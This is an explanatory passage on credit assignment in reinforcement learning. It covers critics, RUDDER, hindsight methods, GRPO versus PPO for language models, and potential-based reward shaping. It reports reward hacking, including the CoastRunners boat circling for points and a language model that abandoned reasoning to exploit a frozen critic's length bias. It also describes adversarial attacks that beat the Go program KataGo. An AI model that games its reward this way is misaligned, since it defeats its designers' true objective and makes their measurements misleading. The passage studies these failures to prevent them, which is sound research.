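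The gifts also made learning harder by adding noise. When their value varied widely around the same average, the actor-critic again stayed near 5 points, even though the gift phase lasted only 50 steps.

Raising gamma extends the horizon but also adds noise from more distant rewards. The best compromise depends on the task. Schulman and colleagues got their best results on two-legged running with a gamma between 0.99 and 0.995. Each step of their simulation lasted a hundredth of a second, so the horizon was only one or two seconds, which was apparently long enough for the agent to learn to stay upright.

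Lambda shortens the span of actual events used to credit an action. With a gamma of 0.99 and a lambda of 0.95, temporal-difference errors more than about 17 steps later have little weight. The agent can still take later consequences into account, because the critic's estimates can already include them.

### RUDDER: moving the reward to the step that earned it

In principle, an agent could fetch the key without a long chain of corrections if something told it, after a few complete attempts, that the key made the difference. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, try to do this by redistributing the final reward. They train a network with a memory, called an LSTM, on finished attempts. It reads each attempt from the beginning and predicts the total return at every step. If the prediction jumps from 5 to 20 when the agent picks up the key, that step receives 15 points:

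new reward at step t = prediction at t − prediction at t − 1

The agent actually receives these rewards, unlike a critic's estimates, but they replace the original reward instead of adding to it. A final correction makes up for any error in the predictions, so every attempt earns the same total as before, and the best policies provably stay the same. An agent can't gain by collecting the key's 15 points and then failing to reach the goal, because later steps subtract any points the return did not justify.

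Learning can be much faster because the reward now arrives right after the action that caused it. One test task, Trace-Back, gives the agent 20 moves on a grid, of which only the first two matter. Going up and then right loses 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. With the final reward at step 20, two versions of RUDDER needed about 1,050 and 1,160 attempts on average to learn the task, compared with about 187,000 for Q(λ), a standard temporal-difference method, and about 36,000 for the best reward-shaping method tested. When the reward arrived at step 6, Q(λ) needed about 15,000 attempts, so the longer delay increased its learning time roughly thirteenfold, while RUDDER's grew by less than half.

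Trace-Back suits RUDDER especially well, because 18 of the 20 moves have no effect on the return. Results were more mixed on 52 Atari games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, three times per game with RUDDER and three times without. Adding RUDDER sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on 20. Its biggest successes included games with long delays, such as Bowling, where points arrive only after a turn of more than 200 frames. RUDDER raised the final score there from 56 to 192.

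In Hero, however, the score fell from about 32,400 to 15,100, which the researchers put down to spurious rewards from the LSTM. In Montezuma's Revenge, both versions scored zero because they never found a reward to redistribute. The LSTM also has trouble with very long sequences. In the Atari tests it handled only about 500 frames at a time, and the critic had to estimate what came after.

Later methods divide up the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several. One learns a reward for each step by requiring the rewards to add up to the return. Another gives every step an equal share, the method Minsky had considered inadequate for complex machines.

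### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turn the usual question around. A critic estimates what will follow from an action. Their method starts from an outcome and estimates how likely it is that the agent took a given action earlier. If the agent took that action more often in attempts with this outcome than it does in general, the action probably helped to bring it about. In the version that uses later states as outcomes, a later reward gives action a this much credit:

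credit = (h(a) / π(a) − 1) × reward

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses a, and h(a) is the probability that the agent chose a, given the state it later reached.

In the three-fork maze, the coin-tossing agent takes the correct turn at the first fork in half of all attempts, so π is 1/2, and in every attempt that reaches the exit, so h is 1. The correct turn therefore gets a credit of +1 for each success. The wrong turn has an h of 0 and gets −1. One attempt in eight succeeds, so the credits average +1/8 and −1/8 over all attempts, which are exactly the advantages of the two turns at that fork. The agent learns about both turns from each success, including the one it did not take.

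The formula also gives irrelevant actions no credit. Suppose the agent picks a red or a blue hat before it enters the maze. The hat has no effect, so h equals π and the credit is zero. GRPO, by contrast, would reinforce choosing the red hat every time the agent wore it to the exit.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three very small tasks, averaging each result over 100 runs. In one, every state in a short chain offered a shortcut to the goal, and their agent was faster than a standard actor-critic at learning to take it. In another, the first choice determined the final reward, but the states in between looked identical and gave random rewards. The version that used later states performed best despite this noise, while a version that used the total return did about as well as the standard method. The third task had two actions with similar, noisy rewards and no delay. Both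 versions learned faster than the standard method, but when the researchers hid which state each action had led to, only the version that used the return still did.

These tasks were small enough for the agent to learn h from its own attempts, which is much harder when successes are rare. After a single success, the red hat looks as necessary as the right turn, because the agent wore it in its only successful attempt. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning h from limited data among the open questions, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) notes that early in training, a policy's actions may carry little information about the return. Researchers have since adapted hindsight methods to language-model agents, which can take many turns before they learn whether they succeeded.

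## What happens when the value estimates are wrong

A critic's mistakes can do more harm than random noise, because training steers the policy towards whatever the critic overestimates. Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions that are all worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each has a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which averages about 1.5.

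Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state. If the next state is the one with ten worthless actions, and gamma is 1, every action leading to it will seem to be worth about 1.5. If there are ten of those actions too, and their estimates contain fresh noise of the same size, the highest will be about 3.

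Overestimation bias is the tendency of the highest value estimate to be too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) that it doesn't depend on the source of the errors. If ten equally good actions have estimates that are right on average but have a mean squared error of 1, the highest estimate must be at least a third of a point too high. The bias would be harmless if it raised every estimate equally, but in practice it raises some more than others, so the agent learns to prefer the wrong states.

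The researchers measured the bias in DQN, a program that had reached human-level scores on many Atari games, by comparing its value estimates with the discounted returns its trained policy earned. In the six games they plotted, the estimates consistently ended up too high. In two of these games the gap was extreme, and the program's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

### Double Q-learning and pessimistic critics

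Van Hasselt had proposed a remedy, double Q-learning, in 2010. It trains two critics on different experience and uses one to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. In the ten-action example, the first critic still picks the action it overestimates most. But the second critic's error for that action is independent of the first's, so its estimate averages 0.

The second critic in the 2015 version, Double DQN, is an older copy of the same network. This brought the estimates much closer to the real returns and raised scores on several games. Nagarajan, White and Machado point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) that some overestimation remains because the copy shares many of the original's errors. Their method trains two sets of estimates, each learning from the other. It reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

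Scott Fujimoto and colleagues took a more pessimistic approach in 2018 with TD3, an algorithm for tasks such as controlling a robot's joints. TD3 also trains two critics, but it learns from whichever estimate is lower. Soft Actor-Critic, another widely used algorithm, does the same. The resulting estimate is often a little too low, which is usually safer than too high because the policy avoids actions that the critic underrates, so the error is less likely to spread to earlier states. But the agent may never try a good action often enough to discover its real value.

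### Learning from fixed data

An agent that acts for itself tends to correct overestimates, because it tries the overrated action and gets less reward than the critic predicted. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, so it can't test its estimates this way.

In the two-zone soccer example, an offline learner that assumed extra shots would score at the recorded rate would choose to shoot every time. The extra shots would probably be worse than the recorded ones, but the learner couldn't correct its estimate because it learns only from recorded data.

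Actions missing from the records are riskier still. Players rarely shoot from their own half, so a network's estimate for such a shot depends mostly on how it extrapolates from other shots. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions the network overestimates, and more training on the same records can spread the error. Offline methods therefore usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimates for actions that the records rarely contain.

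A policy that favors an overrated action can look as though it is hacking its reward. Comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns, as van Hasselt and colleagues did, helps to tell the two apart. An overrated action earns less than the critic predicted, whereas an action that hacks the reward, such as a capture the chess program makes just for the points, earns the predicted amount.

### Go positions that a strong program misjudged

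New experience corrects a critic only in the kinds of states the agent visits. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself, so its value network was trained on few positions that neither side would normally aim for. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent designed to find such positions. The researchers trained it against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play well by ordinary standards.

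The best-known attack on the Go program KataGo is the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Searching further ahead is not a reliable defence, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched up to ten million simulated lines of play (visits) per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and used it to beat a range of superhuman programs.

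KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an existing attacker, after further training, still won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attacker too. The researchers then trained another attacker, which used a larger ring and won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. These win rates are lower than the original attack's, so KataGo's extra training helped. But it did not teach KataGo to judge rings in general, even though humans find these positions easy to handle.

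### Testing critics on reasoning steps

A critic may also misjudge the states that a language model produces. When a model solves a maths problem, the state is the problem and the text written so far, and each new token is an action. The reward usually arrives only when a program checks the final answer. PPO trains a critic to predict, from each partial solution, the chance that the answer will be right.

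In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate the critic's value estimates are. They had a model with 7 billion parameters continue each partial solution 256 times, and took the share of correct answers as the true value. The share of the critic's estimates that fell within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65 percent. The critic did much worse at comparing actions, which credit assignment requires. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as random guessing would.

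This critic looked well trained as measured by explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its estimates account for, which was between 0.7 and 0.9 in these experiments. But a critic can score well by recognising which problems are hard. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured how often a different critic rated a successful attempt above a failed one. When attempts were compared across all problems, it did so 96 percent of the time after reading only 256 tokens of each. When both attempts were at the same problem, it started near chance and reached 84 percent only after 4,096 tokens.

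VinePPO replaces the critic with extra sampling. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that end correctly is the value at that point. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it, as in soccer. Nine samples give a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points when the true chance of a correct ending is 50 percent. But the estimates have no systematic bias, and they become more accurate as the outcome becomes more certain. Between 70 and 90 percent of them were within 5 percentage points of the true value.

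Writing so many continuations made each training step take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, because it needed far fewer steps. It requires the model to return to an earlier point and try again, which is easy with text but usually impossible for an agent that has sent an email or changed a live database.

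### Dropping the critic

GRPO avoids the problem by not valuing intermediate states at all. With no discounting and a lambda of 1, the two methods assign credit as follows:

PPO: credit for token t = return − V(sₜ)

GRPO: credit for every token = (return − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in the successful attempts gets a credit of 1.73, and every token in the failures gets −0.58. In effect, the group average is a value estimate for a single state, the problem before the model has written anything.

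The main attraction of training without a critic is that it takes less memory. PPO's critic is usually a second network about as large as the policy, and Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory it needs at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. If the critic can barely rank the next steps, dropping it does little harm. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, which has no critic, in 2024 and used it to train its R1 reasoning model. Many other developers have adopted it.

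### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) concluded instead that critics needed better training. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they studied why PPO failed on problems that require long reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. It scored only 5.6 percent on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The reward did not cause the collapse, because the program that issued it checked only the final answer, not the length of the response.

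The researchers traced the collapse to the critic. Following common practice, they had started it as a copy of a reward model, which had been trained to score finished answers and gave incomplete ones lower scores. The critic's estimates therefore rose as a response went on, whatever its quality. Tokens near the beginning got credit for the whole rise, which the researchers say pushed the model towards short responses. The final reward did little to correct the early estimates because, with a lambda of 0.95, its weight falls to 0.6 percent at a distance of 100 tokens.

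They first trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, and only then used it to update the policy. They also set lambda to 1 for the critic's targets, so the final reward reached every token at full strength, and kept a lower lambda for the policy. The AIME score rose to 41.9 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made further changes, including a lambda for the policy that increases with the length of the response. VAPO scored 60 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 50 percent for DAPO, an improved method without a critic. VAPO scored only 11 percent when the critic wasn't pretrained, so a badly initialised critic was much worse than none. The critic may not account for the whole 10-point lead, because another change, extra training to imitate correct answers, added about 6 points.

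Making an ordinary critic larger does not seem to help. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and found similar errors at every size. They then built a critic that reasons in words before it rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. It picked the best of eight continuations 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for chance. The trained policy improved less, averaging 51.9 percent on six maths tests against 50.2 percent for GRPO, and training took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. The earlier ByteDance method scored 50.4 percent, hardly better than GRPO, so its large lead on AIME did not carry over to this setting.

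The case for a critic looks stronger in tasks with many turns. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a critic with a group average on two grid games, a simulated shopping site and maths problems. The paper's method checks the critic's explained variance on each batch of attempts, and uses the critic if the figure is positive and the group average otherwise.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
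|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (grid game) | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake (grid game) | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (shopping site) | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Maths problems | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

These are each method's best results during training, on only 32 test problems per task, so small differences mean little. But PPO's lead over GRPO on the three interactive tasks is large. In Sokoban, the PPO critic's estimates were less accurate than a constant prediction for about the first 150 training steps.

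A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, found that methods without a critic still dominate current practice. Li and colleagues cite several recent reasoning and agent systems trained this way. Research on better critics has continued. *ReDiPPO* (2026) shows the critic the reference answer during training, and *Start Classifying* (2026) trains it to predict categories instead of a single number. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a critic that estimates value from a running sum of changes, and improved on PPO's maths scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points with two small models. If agents' tasks keep getting longer, giving every token the same credit will become harder to justify, but nobody has yet shown that a critic justifies the extra computing resources in the largest training runs.

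### A critic used as a reward

A critic's errors are least dangerous when its estimate serves only as a baseline, the number that PPO subtracts from the return. At a lambda of 1, PPO uses only the estimate the critic makes before the agent acts, which is the same for every action. A bad estimate therefore adds noise but does not change which actions receive the most credit on average. Shan and colleagues argue that this makes critics less prone to reward hacking than process reward models, which reward separate steps of reasoning and which language models have learned to exploit. The protection is weaker at a lower lambda, as PPO's collapse shows, because the critic's later estimates then count towards an action's credit.

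Li and colleagues removed this protection by freezing a critic and using its final estimate as the reward. When two responses to the same problem had the same outcome, the critic tended to give the longer one a lower score. The model exploited this flaw by abandoning reasoning, and its responses became 73 percent shorter within 100 training steps.

The researchers then corrected the scores for length and gave a reward of 1 to any score above a threshold and 0 to the rest, so the model gained nothing by raising a passing score further. Response length stayed within 13 percent of its starting value. The model averaged 41.1 percent on four tests, close to the 41.8 percent it reached when trained using PPO with rewards for correct answers. But the critic was still frozen, so if the model had found a wrong answer that scored above the threshold, that answer would have received the full reward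 every time.

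## Intermediate rewards that agents collected in place of the goal

An intermediate reward can lead an agent away from its goal even when the reward is measured correctly. For example, a bicycle can get closer to its destination, or a boat can hit a target, without ever finishing the journey. Researchers have reported agents that collected the same reward repeatedly, reached a milestone in a way that made it useless, or put off finishing to keep collecting rewards.

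### Collecting the same reward again

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal without losing any on the rest. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, so circling helped the agent stay upright.

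In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs of this kind to rewards that are not based on changes in a potential (a number assigned to each state). In one of their examples, designers rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and the robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

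OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat race in the video game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

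The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This was also more than it could have scored by completing the course normally, so the score alone would have suggested that it raced very well.

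A better critic would not have steered the boat back to the race, because circling really did earn more reward.

### How many laps beat arriving

Suppose an agent starts five steps from its goal. It earns 1 point for each step closer, nothing for a step away, and 10 points for arriving. Going straight to the goal earns 15 points. The agent could instead walk five steps away and five steps back, which earns 5 points and returns it to where it started. Three of these laps earn as much as going straight to the goal, and four earn more.

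Discounting makes later laps worth less, but it has to be strong to change the result:

| Gamma | Return from going straight to the goal | Return from endless laps | Laps needed to beat arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | No limit | 4 |
| 0.99 | 14.5 | 48.7 | 4 |
| 0.97 | 13.6 | 15.4 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 12.7 | 8.7 | Never |

The agent could walk one lap and then go to the goal. With a gamma of 0.99, the lap earns 4.7 points, and the agent loses only 1.4 by arriving ten steps later. But after the lap it is back where it started and faces the same choice, so it walks another lap and never arrives. This remains true until gamma falls below about 0.966.

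Lowering gamma is a poor remedy, because an agent with a gamma of 0.95 has a discount horizon of only 20 steps and would give little weight to a more distant goal. A larger reward for reaching the goal would also work, but it would have to be about 46 points with a gamma of 0.99 and about 496 with 0.999. Without discounting or a time limit, no reward would be large enough. It is simpler to subtract a point for each step away from the goal, so that a lap earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that a general version of this remedy works.

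### Milestones reached the wrong way

An agent can also collect a reward for a milestone without making the progress the milestone was meant to indicate. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At every step, the agent earned 0.125 points if its fingertips were close to the first brick, 0.25 if that brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked.

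The researchers reasoned that the brick could be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm was holding it. But while they were designing the rewards, an agent learned to flip the brick, because they had measured the height of the wrong point on it. They do not say which point they used. A point on the underside, for example, would rise if the agent turned the brick over, even if the brick stayed on the table.

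In another case, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. Correcting the reference point would not help here, because the arm really was holding the brick. The designers wanted a grip that would let the agent stack the brick, but the grasping reward was the same for good and bad grips. A critic trained on enough stacking experience would assign the two grips different values.

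### Rewards that favour delay

Popov and colleagues also found that an agent might hold the brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. A skilled agent should still stack the brick, since a stacked brick earns four times as much per step as a held one. Suppose 100 steps remain, and stacking takes 20 steps during which the agent earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, holding the brick for all 100 steps earns 25 points, while a successful stack earns 80.

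But a beginner usually drops it. If a failed attempt earns nothing more, stacking is worth the risk only if it succeeds more than 31 percent of the time. An agent still below that rate earns more by holding on, so it gets little of the stacking practice it needs. The best policy under this reward still reaches the goal, but the agent may never learn it. The boat's best policy, by contrast, was to stay in the lagoon.

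Delay can also be the best policy when a task ends as soon as the agent succeeds. If the agent earns a bonus of b points at every step until then, finishing costs it all the bonuses still to come:

cost of finishing = b / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step has a total discounted value of 2 points if the agent collects it forever. Finishing the task ends the bonus, so an agent that would get only 1 point for success does better by never finishing.

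### From anecdotes to experiments

Most of the early cases are anecdotes, reported by someone who noticed strange behaviour while watching a run. They show ways an intermediate reward can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counted how often similar rewards worked as intended and less conspicuous exploits may have escaped notice.

They also tend to describe only the finished agent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimising a proxy reward makes the policy worse by the designers' true objective. To show that an intermediate reward has this effect, researchers have to measure progress towards the goal with and without it.

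In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues did this with a simplified version of the bicycle problem. Their agent started in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid and had to reach the bottom right. An attempt ended when it arrived or after 10,000 steps. The researchers compared an agent rewarded only at the goal with one that also earned 1 point for every move right or down. They trained each kind of agent 50 times, for 100 attempts each time.

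The agent with the bonus got worse as training went on because it learned to go back and collect the same points again. Walking straight to the goal earned it about 40 bonuses, whereas staying in the grid could earn thousands. A third agent received the same advice as changes in a potential that it learned during training, and it learned much faster than the agent without a bonus. So the advice to move right and down was useful, and the harm came from giving it as a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly by moving in loops.

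The researchers used a similar bonus in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, where it did much less harm. The goal was to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible, so an agent that kept collecting the bonus was also meeting that goal. The bonus still slightly changed what the agent should do. It rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, so an agent that kept the pole perfectly upright would have earned no bonus.

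Popov and colleagues' experiments show that leaving out intermediate rewards can be just as unhelpful. They trained ten agents with each of four reward designs:

| Rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| Stacking only | No progress on the full task |
| Grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp, but very slowly |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| The same three, plus rewards that rose as the hand neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second | Learned the full task |

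The third design's reward guided the agent to the brick but not from there to the stack. The fourth design added guidance for that second stage.

The researchers also trained agents without intermediate rewards. They started attempts at random points along successful runs by a previously trained agent, so the new agent sometimes began with the brick almost in place. With a reward only for stacking, every agent learned the full task within a million steps. This method gives the agent no milestone rewards to exploit, but it requires a person or agent that can already do the task, and a way to start the new agent from points along those successful runs.

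### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the code for intermediate rewards, so they can test many reward functions on the same tasks. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of their tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the end. They trained agents with PPO for 3,000 attempts and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows average success rates for six of the nine MiniGrid tasks. In the other three, no method succeeded more than 7.4 percent of the time.

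| Task | No added reward | Model wrote the reward once | Model revised the reward after trial runs | People wrote the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |

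The rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt lowered success on the three tasks where agents did best without added rewards, although the drop on the small DoorKey grid could be chance. They raised success on the harder tasks, where agents without added rewards hardly ever succeeded, so their success rate could not fall much. Rewards written by people followed a similar pattern, and in FourRooms they lowered success even more than the model's did.

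One of the model's reward functions for the larger DoorKey grid gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time. The researchers used a gamma of 0.99, so walking forever was worth more than reaching the goal, as in the earlier example with the same numbers.

The average for this task was 58.3 percent, but some reward functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all, with a standard deviation of about 47 points. Nearly all of this variation came from the choice of function, since the randomness of training added only 0.3 points. The two most common kinds of failure were bonuses for every step and code based on a misunderstanding of the game, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. The success rates in the table therefore measure how reliable the rewards were, not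 how often agents hacked them.

To repair a reward function, Wang and colleagues trained an agent with it for 500 attempts, then compared the agent's average reward with its success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 percent, a program warned the language model that the agent might be collecting added rewards without finishing. The model then rewrote the function, up to three times. A similar check would have caught the boat in the lagoon if OpenAI had recorded how often it finished the race.

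The warning can be wrong, because an agent that is learning properly may also collect the reward for finding a key many times before it first reaches the goal. When the researchers removed the warning in KeyCorridor, average success rose from 71 to 100 percent. The size of the gain is uncertain because they ran only three seeds of each version and results on this task vary widely.

The warnings may not explain most of the improvement. When the model received only the reward and success figures, the success rate was 68.6 percent on the larger DoorKey grid and 11.5 percent in KeyCorridor. A general list of common mistakes, without any warning about the specific function, raised these rates to 87.6 and 70.7 percent.

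The researchers then gave the model the list and a full description of the game before it wrote its first function, and tested whether revision still helped. They ran this test on both tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect varied by task and model, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten seeds per comparison, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But telling a model about known exploits before it writes a reward adds almost no work, whereas each round of revision requires training another agent.

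## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

The theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 generalises the remedy for the agent that walked in laps, which was to subtract a point for every step away from the goal. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and pays the agent an added reward whenever it moves from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent still receives the task's own reward, and a policy is optimal with the added rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. This holds whatever potential the designer chooses. A chess program's potential could be the number of pieces it has captured, or it could be random. A poor choice can still slow learning.

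### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounting multiplies the second added reward by γ, the third by γ², and so on, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After n steps, only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

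If the agent runs forever, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent was in s₀ before it chose anything, so no policy can change this total. The soccer credits cancelled in the same way, but without discounting. Here each pair of terms still cancels because the γ in the formula matches the extra step of discounting on the later term.

The same argument applies from any state onward, so shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

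Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

This is true for every policy, not only the best one, so the advantages stay the same. A policy within one point of the optimum with shaping is also within one point of it without shaping.

The agent that walked in laps started five steps from the goal and earned 10 points for arriving. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and gamma is 0.99, moving from five steps away to four earns an added reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 points. Moving back, which closes the loop, loses 0.95 points.

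| Behaviour | Task reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.61 | 5 | 14.61 |
| One ten-step lap, then the goal | 8.69 | 5 | 13.69 |
| Laps forever | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A lap by itself earns 0.48 points of added reward. But it also delays the 5 points that the agent would have earned by walking to the goal, which reduces their value by exactly 0.48. The only remaining difference is the 0.92 points lost by reaching the goal late, which is the same with or without shaping.

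The cancellation works only if the designer rewards changes in the potential. If the designer instead rewards the potential itself at every step, or adds up separate scores for steps of reasoning, the total depends on the route.

### What the converse assumes

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from such scaling, added rewards based on potentials are the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing else about the task. Any other added reward makes a worse policy look best under some combination of task rewards and consequences of actions.

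Some other bonuses are also harmless. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the earlier proofs relied on tasks designed to make a bonus fail. In a task that never ends, for example, a bonus with the same average for every action in every state leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the original result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But a designer has to know a task well to use such exceptions. In practice, many designers add bonuses without a guarantee, as OpenAI did when it trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2.

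### The ideal potential is a value estimate

Some potentials help much more than others. The best is the optimal value function V*, which gives the return that a perfect agent would earn from each state. With it, the shaped reward for a step is

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

In the three-fork maze, V* is 1 at every fork and 0 at a dead end. A wrong turn therefore gives an immediate reward of −1, and a correct turn gives 0. The correct turn at the last fork also gives 0, because the agent earns 1 point at the exit but loses the potential of 1. The agent can now learn each turn separately, without ever having found the exit.

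This shaped reward is also the temporal-difference error of a perfect critic. Good shaping amounts to giving the agent a good value estimate as reward, in a form it can't exploit as it could an ordinary bonus. Generalised advantage estimation does much the same with a learned critic. It uses the critic's estimates as potentials, then discounts the shaped rewards by γλ instead of γ.

If the potential is accurate, the agent hardly needs to look ahead. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, describe earlier work that trained a controller directly on a physical machine with a discount factor of zero. The main case study in that earlier work, balancing a pole on a cart, used a value function from a simulation as the potential. When the value function was too inaccurate, the researchers had to raise the discount factor.

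A designer who already knew V* would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can be easy to make. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move went as intended 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. With t as the estimated length of the whole task and n as the number of flags collected, one of their potentials was

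Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

If t is 40 steps, each new flag raises the potential by 8. Returning to a flag earns nothing, because n does not change. Designers can therefore reward milestones safely by basing the potential on how much of the task is complete.

### The same as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that giving a Q-learning agent shaping rewards is equivalent to changing its initial predictions of future reward. Suppose one agent starts with all its action values at zero and receives shaping rewards based on Φ, while another receives no shaping rewards but starts with its action values in each state s set to Φ(s). If both agents have the same experiences, each update changes their action values by the same amount.

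In the maze, let the potentials be 1/8 at the first fork and 1/4 at the second, and let gamma be 1. After a right turn at the first fork, the shaped agent gets an added reward of 1/4 − 1/8, so its error is 1/8. The other agent gets no reward, but its estimate for the second fork is 1/8 higher than its estimate for the first, so its error is also 1/8.

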